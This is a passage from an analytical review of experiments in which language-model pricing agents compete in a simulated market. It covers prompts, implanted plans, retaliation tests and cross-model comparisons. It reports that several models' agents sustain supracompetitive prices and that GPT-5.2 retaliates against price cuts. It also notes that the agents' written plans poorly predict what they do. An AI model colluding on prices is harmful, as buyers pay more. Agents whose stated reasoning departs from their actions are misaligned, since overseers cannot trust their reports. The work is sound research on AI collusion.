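| P1 | GPT-4 | 21 | Above 1.689 | Above 0.48 | Fish and colleagues |
| P2 | GPT-4 | 21 | 1.689 | 0.48 | Fish and colleagues |
| P3 | GPT-4 | 12 | 1.685 | 0.47 | Fish and colleagues |
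| P1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 1.730 | 0.57 | Garra |
| P1 and regulator's warning | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 1.582 | 0.24 | Garra |
| P2 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 1.398 | -0.17 | Garra |
| Discount factor 0.95 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 1.801 | 0.73 | Keppo and colleagues |
| Discount factor 0 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 1.472 | 0.00 | Keppo and colleagues |
| Discount factor 0.95 | GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.312 | 1.86 | Keppo and colleagues |
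| Discount factor 0.95, told not to collude | GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1.044 | -0.95 | Keppo and colleagues |

Two of the prompt wordings that remove high prices do so by changing the seller's task. A seller told that future profit is worthless no longer pursues long-run profit, and one told not to collude has a second goal that may conflict with the first. These results show that the models follow instructions, but they do little to support the claim that high prices under ordinary instructions are an artefact.

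P2 is the more serious test because it keeps the long-run profit goal and adds only advice that a shopkeeper might give. It lowered GPT-4's prices but left them almost halfway between the competitive and joint-monopoly levels. It removed the effect for DeepSeek-V3.1 on average, though not in every run.

The sceptical reading is therefore wrong for GPT-4, at least under the prefixes tried so far, but plausible for DeepSeek-V3.1. The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is also hard to reconcile with the view that capable models generally tend to keep prices high. DeepSeek-V3.1 is much newer than GPT-4, and Garra chose it because it priced sensibly as a monopolist, yet its copies do not reliably keep prices high under P2. The results best fit a trait that differs between models and that the prompt can strengthen or suppress. Fish and colleagues have since repeated P1 with the newer GPT-5.2 and again found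 supracompetitive prices, but they did not repeat P2, which is more likely to remove the effect.

Because results depend on the prompt's wording, tests with mixed pairs are also harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shared a market and reached a price index of 0.4. That would suggest that mixing models raises prices under P2, where the two identical-model results average about 0.16, but lowers them under P1, where they average above 0.5.

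## Whether fear of a price war holds prices up

Fish and colleagues think that GPT-4 sellers keep prices high, especially under P1, partly because they worry about starting a price war. A more mundane explanation is that a seller starts with a high price, finds it profitable, and never seriously tries a lower one.

For mixed pairs, it matters whether prices stay high because sellers fear retaliation or because they have stopped changing their prices. A threat of retaliation works only if the rival connects its own price cut with the lower prices that follow, and a different model may not make that connection. But two sellers that settle at 1.80 and stop experimenting will stay there whether or not they use the same model, even if neither takes the other's price into account.

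### Implanting a plan

To test whether worry about price wars affects prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation, which would be impossible with human subjects. Each seller keeps notes to itself in two files, "plans" and "insights". The researchers reset a finished run to just before an early round, replace one seller's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erase its insights, and have GPT-4 set the price again. They then compare this price with the one the seller set in that round of the original run.

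Fish and colleagues used three sentences from the plans of P1 sellers and repeated the procedure for both sellers in all 42 runs and for each of rounds 2 to 13, making 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 comparisons. On average, the implanted sentence raised the price by 0.039 (p < 0.0001), or almost 0.09 on the price index. The monopoly markup, the amount by which the joint-monopoly price exceeds the unit cost, is 0.925. They describe the increase as about 5% of this markup, but it is closer to 4%.

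The price rose by 0.058 in P2 runs but only by 0.020 in P1 runs. Fish and colleagues infer that P1 sellers are already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they do not write this down, so the sentence raises their prices less.

A reverse test implanted four sentences about undercutting and produced 4,032 comparisons. Prices fell by 0.038 on average, by 0.050 in P1 runs and 0.025 in P2 runs.

Erasing the insights is a confound, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge, because the loss of the old notes may itself change the seller's price. The reverse test involved the same erasure but moved prices the other way, so the gap of 0.077 between the two kinds of sentence must come from their wording. But if losing the notes raised prices by 0.02 on its own, the price-war sentences would account for only half of the 0.039 rise. Implanting an irrelevant sentence would have shown how much the erasure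 alone changed prices.

Another problem is that all three implanted sentences contain advice about pricing as well as a reason for it. One begins "Avoid drastic price drops", and a seller that follows its notes would probably charge more after reading those four words, with or without a mention of price wars. Implantation therefore shows that GPT-4's notes influence its prices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fearing retaliation. It also measures a single price in one of the first 13 rounds, whereas the high prices that need explaining occur in the last 50 of 300 rounds.

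### What the sellers write in their plans

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans from the 42 runs mention a price war, and about 60% of those 239 come from P1 runs. Fish and colleagues used a standard program to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embeddings of 221 of the 239 were closer to those of sentences such as "Avoid a price war" than to those of sentences such as "Start a price war".

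One sentence in 370 is weak evidence of a motive. Fish and colleagues reply that implantation had a weaker effect in P1 runs, which suggests the sellers have a concern they seldom state. They also used the embeddings to sort all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters and asked another model, GPT-4o, to label each cluster in four words. The cluster most typical of P2, labeled "Continue undercutting competitor's price", supplied the sentences for the reverse test. The cluster most typical of P1 is about keeping prices within the same profitable range. The second most typical of P1 is about reducing production costs, which the sellers cannot do, so not everything in the plans can be guiding the price.

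The clusters show that the two prefixes lead to different plans, but they give little support to the price-war explanation in particular. A seller might well plan to stay within a profitable range because it fears retaliation, or because it has found a price that works and stopped looking.

Garra found far more sentences about price wars in the plans of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, 1,610 in all. P1 sellers wrote 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding a price war, and P2 sellers wrote 69.7% of the sentences about starting one. Garra could not afford to repeat the implantation, so it is unclear whether these sentences affected DeepSeek's prices.

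### How sellers respond to each other's prices

Fish and colleagues also looked for rewards and punishments in the prices themselves. They estimated the equation

$$p_t = a + \kappa\, p_{t-1} + \beta\, r_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

where $p_t$ is a seller's price in round $t$, $r_{t-1}$ is its rival's price in the round before, and $a$ is a constant for each seller in each run. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how sticky the seller's own price is, and $\beta$ how strongly it follows its rival. The data come from rounds 101 to 300. Garra estimated the same equation for DeepSeek-V3.1.

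| Model and prefix | Own previous price ($\kappa$) | Rival's previous price ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

A positive $\beta$ means a seller tends to charge less after its rival charges less, and a positive $\kappa$ means this response takes several rounds to fade. With GPT-4, both coefficients are larger under P1, the prefix with the higher prices. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a steeper reward-and-punishment scheme under P1. Under P2, the evidence that GPT-4 responds to its rival at all is weak (p < 0.10).

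But the response is too small to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to about 1.61, its most profitable price for a single round, earning 3.7 extra in that round. If it then returns to 1.80, a rival that behaves according to the P1 coefficients will charge 0.019 less in the next round and raise its price again over the following ones. This costs the first seller about 2.0 in total, so the cut is still profitable. However, the coefficients mostly reflect small price changes, and GPT-4 might respond more sharply to a large one.

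A positive $\beta$ doesn't prove punishment either, because a seller that maximizes only current-round profit also lowers its price when its rival does. In the standard market, its best reply falls by roughly 0.4 for each unit the rival cuts. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, into the market of Fish and colleagues and told it that future profit did not count. It had no reason to punish its rival, yet its $\beta$ was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4 under P1.

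Stronger responses did not go with higher prices among the DeepSeek sellers either. They followed their rivals more closely under P2, where the average price ended up below the competitive level. Garra cautions that their prices levelled off early, so the regression may mainly describe prices that had stopped moving.

Better statistics would not solve the underlying problem, because a threat of a price war that works never has to be carried out and so leaves no trace in the prices.

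### The objection from too little exploration

Economists have had this argument before, about Q-learning programs. Such a program usually picks the price that has looked most profitable so far, and occasionally tries a random one, less often as training goes on. If a low price happened to do badly the few times it was tried, the program may never learn that undercutting is profitable.

Abada and Lambin (2020) found that programs that buy and sell stored electricity quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which the researchers argue can result from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how high prices persist, in which programs lock in fixed prices once they stop experimenting. According to the literature review in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning programs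 that explore enough show no collusion.

Calvano and colleagues ran a test that seemed to answer the objection that high prices result only from poor exploration. Once their programs had finished learning, they forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The rival then cut its own price, and both prices gradually went back up. If poor exploration were the only cause of high prices, the rival would have no particular reason to react. In the later paper *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices are "spurious" and examine how the amount and type of exploration determine whether programs learn to genuinely collude.

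Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel doubt that a forced price cut can establish whether fear of a price war holds prices up. They show that pricing rules with no punishment scheme can also lead a rival to cut its price and then return to a high one. Ruling this out would require checking every possible departure from the high price, which they managed only for a market with two prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, came close to such a check in the standard 15-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, switched off learning, and repeated the forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the rival also lowered its price in 960 pairs, which is hard to explain as a way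 to discourage undercutting. They then computed the most profitable long-run plan against each rival's fixed rule, which earned 17.5% more on average than the program was earning. Prices had stayed high because neither program had ever tried that plan.

The researchers also paired programs from different training runs, without further learning. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, although every program used the same algorithm and had the same kind of training. The high prices therefore depended on the two programs having trained together. Language-model sellers have not trained together, so they can't have learned such a habit with a particular partner, and any tendencies they do have apply with every partner.

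The exploration objection still applies to them in a simpler form. Both P1 and P2 include an instruction to explore, but each seller decides how much. With a $\kappa$ of 0.919, DeepSeek-V3.1 under P1 barely changes its price from one round to the next, as one would expect of a seller that has stopped exploring.

### Forced price cuts with language models

Tran and Yu ran the forced-cut test on language-model sellers. They copy a market in mid-run, including the price history, the sellers' notes and the random numbers that the software will use to sample the models' answers. In one copy, they make a seller charge 10% less for one round. Both copies then continue, and any difference in the rival's next price is due to the cut. (OpenAI's servers reproduce the random numbers only approximately, which adds noise.)

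Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and one is then forced to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival also charges 1.63, but charges 1.81 in the copy of the run without the forced cut, it has matched the full cut and its response is 1. A seller that maximizes only its current profit would have a response of about 0.4. To count as punishment, a response must be clearly larger than that, and the cut must not increase the profit of the seller that made it.

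The table shows the results in the market of Fish and colleagues. "Short-sighted" sellers had instructions to consider only the current round.

| Sellers | Average price index | Response to a 10% cut | Response of a seller maximizing current profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, P1 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, P1, short-sighted | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b, P1 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
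| gpt-oss-20b, P1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, P2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

GPT-5.2 matches price cuts in full. In one run that had settled at 1.81, Tran and Yu kept the prices and the sellers' notes, including a written rule to match cuts, and changed only the goal, so that future profit no longer counted. GPT-5.2's response to a cut dropped to 0.40. It followed its rule only when future profit counted, so it wasn't merely copying its rival out of habit. This is the best evidence so far that a language model holds prices up by retaliation.

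The retaliation did not reliably produce a cartel. Only two of the eight 100-round runs settled at prices that would suit a cartel, about 1.81 and 1.87. In another, both sellers stayed at 2.56, far above the joint-monopoly price, and earned only 61% of the competitive profit. One plan included a rule to match any price below 2.55 and then return to 2.56, so the threat helped maintain a price that was bad for both sellers. The other five runs ended with low, unequal or still-falling prices. Average profit over the eight runs was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

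How much a price cut costs the seller is also uncertain. The seller lost 0.28 and 0.41 of one round's competitive profit in the two cartel-like runs, but it also lost 0.29 against the short-sighted rival, partly because its own later prices changed. Tran and Yu therefore base their verdict on the size of the response.

With a shorter prompt of their own, they found high prices that did not depend on the threat of a price war. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, reached an average price index of 1.86, equivalent to a price of about 2.31. When one was forced to cut its price to the one that would earn it the most in a single round, the other hardly reacted (0.09), and the first gained 3.8 times a round's competitive profit over seven rounds. Even with no rival, a seller in this market can't earn more than about 2.5 times that profit in one round, so the first must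 have gone on earning more afterwards. This was presumably because the forced cut had shown it that a lower price was more profitable, which fits the exploration objection.

The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so nobody knows whether the high prices in the original experiment would survive a forced price cut.

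### A market with one seller that retaliates

Tran and Yu also trained versions of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding them for profit against simple scripted rivals. One version, trained against a rival that always copied its last price, learned to charge 2.00, twice the unit cost, and to ignore what the rival did. Another, trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, learned to copy the rival's last price.

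Two copies of either version charge 2.00 and earn about 50% more than under competition, so the pairs differ noticeably only in how they respond to a forced price cut. Copies of the first version ignore the cut, which makes it profitable, while copies of the second match it, so it loses money. The second result often failed to recur. When Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times, only four of the resulting pairs made a 10% cut unprofitable at a high price.

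They then put one seller of each version in the same market, and both again charged 2.00. When the seller that ignores its rival cut its price, the other matched the cut, and the seller that cut first lost about half of a round's competitive profit. The matching seller gained 0.40 when it cut its own price, because the other did not respond. Buyers paid as much as they would have with two copies of either version, although only one of the sellers would retaliate against a price cut.

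This suggests that a mixed market can hold a high price without both sellers understanding the threat of a price war, or even posing one. But these two sellers were versions of one model, and both had arrived at 2.00 during training, so they never had to find a common price from different starting points, as models from different developers might have to.

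## Other models paired with their own copies

If high prices come from a general tendency of language models, or from the sellers being copies, they should appear with other models too. Researchers have now run the two-seller market with pairs of copies of more than a dozen models besides GPT-4. The resulting prices range from near the joint-monopoly level to below cost, and some of this variation comes from differences between the experiments rather than between the models.

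### GPT-5.2 with the original prompt

Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They set its reasoning effort to "high", which lets the model write more intermediate text before it answers. They also used a newer design for the sellers' memory, but kept the market and the run length the same. The table gives results from the last 50 rounds of 21 runs.

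| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| Price index | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Profit per seller | 27.19 | 29.19 |
| Profit index | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Fish and colleagues describe both the average price and the average profit as "about halfway" between the competitive and joint-monopoly levels. That is accurate for the median price and roughly accurate for the average profit, but the average price is 70% of the way up.

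If both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run, each would have earned 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. The actual average index was 0.43, so prices must have varied a lot, either between runs or between the two sellers in a run. For example, 18 runs at a price of 1.67 and three at 2.50 would give an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.6, with medians close to the real ones. One of Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 pairs did overprice in this way, getting stuck at 2.56. Part of the high average price may therefore be a mistake that costs both buyers and sellers money, and the median is probably a better guide to a typical run.

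A typical run with GPT-5.2 sellers still ended well above the competitive price, so the original result was not specific to GPT-4, a model from 2023. However, GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4 at turning high prices into profit. Under the same prompt, GPT-4 sellers had earned close to the joint-monopoly level.

### Seven models with one prompt

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how language models make economic decisions, offers a broader comparison. One test measures collusiveness in the standard market, with 21 runs of 300 rounds per model (12 for GPT-4.1). The researchers call its results preliminary.

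Each run's score is its price index over the last 50 rounds, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The researchers also tested each model without a competitor to see whether it could find the most profitable price, which is about 1.80 for a lone seller in this market. A model passes a run of this test if the middle 80% of its last 100 prices are within 5% of that price. The table's last column gives each model's score out of 100 at the easiest level of a separate one-seller pricing benchmark, in which demand changes over time.

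| Model | Collusiveness score | Standard deviation between runs | One-seller test passed | Pricing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 | 87.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
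| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 | 88.6 |

The scoring rule makes low scores hard to interpret because it counts runs with a price index below zero as zero. If half of a model's runs end at an index of -0.3 and half at 0.3, prices are competitive on average, but the model scores 0.15. Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.14 is therefore weak evidence of supracompetitive pricing. The rule also caps each run at 1, which understates overpricing. A run that ends at a price of 2.50 counts as 1 instead of 2.3, so GPT-5.2's average of 0.70 would probably be lower under this rule.

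The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is far too large for the scoring rule or chance to explain. Both models passed the one-seller test every time and had the same prompt in the same market, yet copies of one model priced most of the way to the joint-monopoly level while copies of the other priced competitively. This is hard to reconcile with a tendency to price high that all capable models share. The gap also shows that sellers don't price high merely because they are copies, since two GPT-5 sellers are as alike as two GPT-4o sellers.

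Within each developer's range, the newer model scored lower. But GPT-5.2, which is newer than all seven models, priced high, so it is unclear whether the effect is fading as models improve. Fish and colleagues note that GPT-5 ran at its default reasoning effort and that the sellers' design was different.

The prompts differed too, and this may matter more. P1 makes long-run profit the top priority. *EconEvals* instructs the model to maximize profits and explore thoroughly, but its prompt doesn't mention the long run, and the competitor appears only in the data on past prices. GPT-5 may take this to mean maximizing the profit from the next price. When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 sellers to consider only the current round, the sellers' price index fell to 0.01, almost the same as GPT-5's score. GPT-4o priced high without any mention of the long run, so the models may differ mainly in the time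 horizon they assume when the prompt doesn't specify one. Running GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with both prompts would settle this fairly cheaply.

### Runs of 3,000 rounds

The consultancy Keystone expects smarter models to reach the competitive price sooner, based on a small experiment of its own. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues used the P1 wording with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini. They did eight two-seller runs with each model, each lasting 3,000 rounds, ten times the usual length.

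Prices fell and settled near the competitive level. This took 500 to 700 rounds with o3-mini. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs it had not reached the competitive price after 3,000 rounds. Bagaria and colleagues report no evidence of sustained tacit collusion, which fits the o3-mini runs but fits the GPT-4o runs less well. They published charts but not average prices, so readers can't calculate a price index or tell how far prices in the slower runs still had to fall.

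Keystone gives two explanations for the difference from the GPT-4 result, run length and model quality, and run length is the more convincing. If o3-mini needed at least 500 rounds to reach the competitive price, its prices were still too high at round 300, when the original experiment ended, so an experiment of that length with o3-mini might also have found supracompetitive prices. The same applies to GPT-4o, which has the highest score in *EconEvals* after 300 rounds but often lowered its prices in the longer runs. The two studies used different prompts, but their results are compatible if GPT-4o starts with high prices and lowers them slowly.

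A slow fall in prices can still be expensive for buyers. 600 rounds last 25 days for a shop that changes its prices every hour, and more than a year and a half for one that changes them once a day. Bagaria and colleagues expect inflated prices to persist for a while in industries where prices change less often.

Keystone changed both the model and the run length, so comparing its results with the original experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Nobody has run GPT-4 for 3,000 rounds, so it is unclear whether its prices would have fallen too.

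The case for model quality is based on two models. Bagaria and colleagues rank models by a general intelligence index, on which GPT-4 scores 36, GPT-4o 50 and o3-mini 63. This index is a poor measure of pricing skill. In Keystone's own one-seller test, o3-mini always found the best price, usually within 50 rounds, but GPT-4o succeeded only 33% of the time, although 33% of eight runs is not a whole number. GPT-4, which has the lowest score of the three, had passed all its one-seller runs when Fish and colleagues selected it.

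GPT-5.2 is also a problem for this explanation. It is a much stronger reasoning model than o3-mini, and its prices were still high at round 300. They might have fallen by round 700, but Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 matches a rival's price cuts in full when future profit counts, which gives some reason to expect that at least some of its pairs would keep prices high.

### Small open-weight models

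Lee and Park (2026) report the lowest prices in *Faithful yet Collusive*. They tested three proprietary models and six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with three to five runs of 300 rounds for each model and prompt. Under Prompt A, the model's goal is the highest long-run cumulative profit. Prompt B adds a one-sentence reminder that a lower price may attract customers from the competitor.

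Their results need a correction before they can be compared with anyone else's. Lee and Park report a profit index, averaged over all 300 rounds, and state the correct benchmark prices of 1.47 and 1.92. But the profits they assign to those prices are 18.3 and 31.6 (per 100 potential buyers), while the standard demand formula gives 22.3 and 33.75. Their figures are what the formula yields if the differentiation parameter of 0.25 is left out. The simulated market itself seems to have included the parameter, because the highest index in any round is 1.161, which is where the true joint-monopoly profit falls on their scale. Competitive profit falls at about 0.30 on the same scale, so the conversion is

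$$\text{corrected index} = \frac{\text{published index} - 0.30}{0.86}$$

| Model | Published, prompt A | Published, prompt B | Corrected, prompt A | Corrected, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.49 | -0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.08 | -0.02 | -0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.25 | -0.84 | -0.06 | -1.33 |
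| Gemma 9B | -0.41 | -1.36 | -0.83 | -1.93 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | -0.60 | -1.03 | -1.04 | -1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | -1.03 | -1.24 | -1.55 | -1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -1.30 | -3.09 | -1.86 | -3.95 |

After the correction, Mistral 7B earns almost exactly the competitive profit under prompt A and less under prompt B, though it had seemed to earn more under both. Claude Haiku 4.5 falls below the competitive profit under prompt B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 remains far above it under both prompts.

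A corrected index of about -1.95 means zero profit. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this under prompt A, which is consistent with both sellers charging about 1.02, barely above the unit cost of 1. Under prompt B, each seller lost about 23 per round, slightly more than it would have earned under competition. That loss corresponds to a price of about 0.54. Prices that are too high can also cause low profits, but not losses. Lee and Park's price paths for three-seller markets are consistent with this, with Llama below cost, Qwen-2.5 32B at cost and Mistral near the competitive price.

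All nine models earned less under prompt B. Unlike P1 and P2, prompts A and B differ only in the remark about undercutting. With so few runs, the size of the effect on any one model is uncertain, but all nine would be unlikely to earn less if the remark had no effect.

GPT-5's result helps explain its low score in *EconEvals*. With a prompt that mentions long-run profit, its copies reached a profit index of 0.42, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 0.43 under P1. The studies differ in other ways, including the rounds they average over, but these results are consistent with GPT-5 keeping prices up only when prompted to consider the future.

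Not all open-weight models price low. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, patient pairs of a DeepSeek-R1 version averaged 1.80. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually priced above the competitive level under P1, although only about 5% of those runs exceeded the joint-monopoly price. Garra also found that its two sellers tended to end up at similar prices, whether high or low. Small models don't always price low either. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, and its copies priced far above the joint-monopoly level in Tran and Yu's market.

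### When a model cannot price on its own

A seller that sets a low price may be competing, or it may be bad at setting prices. The one-seller test is meant to tell these apart. A model with no rival has no one to undercut or collude with, so if it still misses the best price, it is bad at setting prices, and its low prices in a pair are weak evidence of how it treats competitors. For this reason, Fish and colleagues ran the original two-seller experiment only with a model that had passed the test, and Garra rejected DeepSeek-V3, which failed it.

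Lee and Park report no such test, and their sellers had much less information. In the published prompt, a seller sees only the two previous prices and its own cumulative profit. It keeps no notes, and the prompt does not include the unit cost, though Lee and Park elsewhere describe the cost as known. If the sellers received nothing more, they could not work out what they had earned in the last round, let alone compare the profits from different prices. Llama's sellers may have priced below cost because they didn't know the cost.

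The same lack of information makes it harder to interpret the high prices as collusion. The prompt asks for a price between 0 and 4, and the midpoint of that range, 2.00, happens to be close to the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. Two sellers that always charged 2.00 would have a corrected profit index of 0.96, higher than that of any model in the table. In the three-seller run that Lee and Park plot for Claude Sonnet 4.5, prices settled close to 2.00 within 20 rounds. The sellers could have been avoiding competition, or the model could have made a reasonable first guess and had no reason to change it. The experiment is better evidence of how models set prices with very little information than of whether they collude.

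A model that fails a one-seller test may still be competent at pricing. Profit changes slowly near the best price, so a lone seller that stays at 1.65 or 1.95 earns about 95% of the maximum but fails the test in *EconEvals*. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all three of its runs but did almost as well as GPT-5 on the pricing benchmark. The result can also depend on the setup. GPT-4o passed every run in *EconEvals* but only a third of Keystone's.

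Lack of skill cannot explain the low prices of the strongest models. Of the six models with a benchmark score in *EconEvals*, GPT-5 has the highest score and is the least collusive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o have the lowest scores and are the most collusive. Among the other three, higher scores also go with less collusion. Six models are too few to establish that skill lowers prices, and the more skilled models are mostly newer and may differ in other ways. But the pattern raises the possibility that some high prices come from sellers that are slow to find a profitable price cut, which is the exploration objection again.

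Under the prompt in *EconEvals*, these differences are large enough that GPT-4o paired with GPT-5 could price much lower than two GPT-4o sellers even if mixing models itself had no effect. The baseline for that mixed pair is about 0.38.

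## Pairs that differ in patience, data, size or algorithm

Even when two sellers use models from the same developer, one may plan further ahead, see more market data or run on a smaller version of the model. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences one at a time and concluded that collusion between language models is fragile because it depends on the sellers being alike in ways that real firms seldom are. Most of the sellers in their experiments run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger DeepSeek-R1.

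### How much patience a high price needs

Keppo and colleagues first work out what theory predicts. In their model, each seller can charge only a high price or the competitive price. Both start high, and once either cuts its price, both charge the competitive price for good. A seller keeps its price high if its patience $\delta$ is at least

$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{comp}}}$$

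Here $\pi_{\text{high}}$ is a seller's profit when both charge the high price, $\pi_{\text{comp}}$ its profit when both charge the competitive price, and $\pi_{\text{cut}}$ its profit in the round when it alone cuts. If the high price is the joint-monopoly price of the standard market, the threshold is

$$\frac{36.8 - 33.75}{36.8 - 22.3} \approx 0.21$$

This threshold is lower than the 0.4 that Calvano and colleagues report because the only cut sellers can make in this model is to 1.473, which is less tempting than a cut to 1.66. A lower target price requires less patience, only about 0.04 for a price of 1.60. Both sellers have to meet the threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to bring the price down.

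A price cut is also more tempting if the rival may not notice it. If the rival detects a cut with probability $\rho$, the threshold becomes

$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}} + \rho\,(\pi_{\text{high}} - \pi_{\text{comp}})}$$

With the same profits, the minimum patience needed rises from 0.21 when the rival detects every price cut to 0.35 when it detects half of them and 0.73 when it detects one in ten. If the rival never detects a cut, no amount of patience is enough.

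The formula predicts that poorer monitoring makes high prices harder to sustain, but not by much when sellers are patient. At a $\delta$ of 0.95, the value in most of the experiments, a seller would keep to the joint-monopoly price even if its rival noticed only one in 70 of its price cuts.

### What the pairs charged

The experiments use the standard market, and each seller's prompt includes a discount factor along with the usual cost, price history and notes. Before the main experiments, Keppo and colleagues tested the model as a lone seller to check that it could set prices competently. It settled at 1.82, close to the most profitable price. A full run took two to three days of computing, so they limited each condition to ten runs.

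| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price | Price index | Rounds until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 1.472 | 0% | 0.00 | 159 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
| Full data and own data only | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 1.775 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |
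| Language model and frozen Q-learning program | 1.506 | 2% | 0.07 | Never |
| Language model and adaptive Q-learning program | 1.583 | 8% | 0.24 | Never |

Compared with two patient sellers, every difference except size clearly lowers the price. How strongly this shows that collusion is fragile depends partly on the stopping rule. A run ends once the two prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if they never do. Keppo and colleagues treat such convergence as a sign of sustained collusion, but two short-sighted sellers also converge, at the competitive price and sooner than patient ones. Because the rule doesn't require stable prices, a run can also end while both prices are still falling. In Keystone's experiment, o3-mini took at least 500 rounds to reach the competitive price, and most of Keppo and colleagues' runs ended long before that.

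For pairs that never converged, the price in the table is the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, averaged over the runs. If one seller charged 1.50 and the other 1.80 in that round, the run would count as 1.50 instead of the average, 1.65. The results for Q-learning may therefore understate what buyers paid.

### A patient seller with a short-sighted rival

The patient seller's prompt gives a discount factor of 0.95, and its rival's prompt gives a factor of 0. Both sellers run on the same model, so the difference in patience is a difference in the prompt, like the difference between P1 and P2. *AI Pricing, Agent Heterogeneity, and Collusion*, an earlier version of the study, called it a difference in "sophistication", which might suggest that a clever model was facing a simple one.

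According to the theory, this pair should fall to the competitive price because the short-sighted seller has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut, but its prices stayed 10% above that level. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted seller about 1.60.

Price leadership can explain this without any threat of punishment. A short-sighted seller raises its price when its rival does, because its best single-round reply goes up. If the patient seller knows this and commits to one price, it earns the most at about 1.64, almost exactly what it charged. The short-sighted seller's best reply to 1.65 is 1.55, and charging 1.60 instead lowers its profit by less than 1%. The outcome is close to what two competent sellers with these goals would reach without colluding.

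The comparison with two patient sellers also makes the effect of mixing look larger than it is. The natural baseline for the mixed pair is the average price of the two identical pairs, 1.637, and the mixed pair charged 1.619. Nearly all of the fall in price comes from replacing a patient seller with one that prices lower, and very little from the sellers being different.

### A seller that cannot see its rival's prices

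In the next condition, both sellers are patient, but one sees only its own prices, sales and profits. The average price fell to 1.576. In the run described in detail, the seller with less data started at 1.60 and stayed there. The other tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, close to its most profitable single-round reply.

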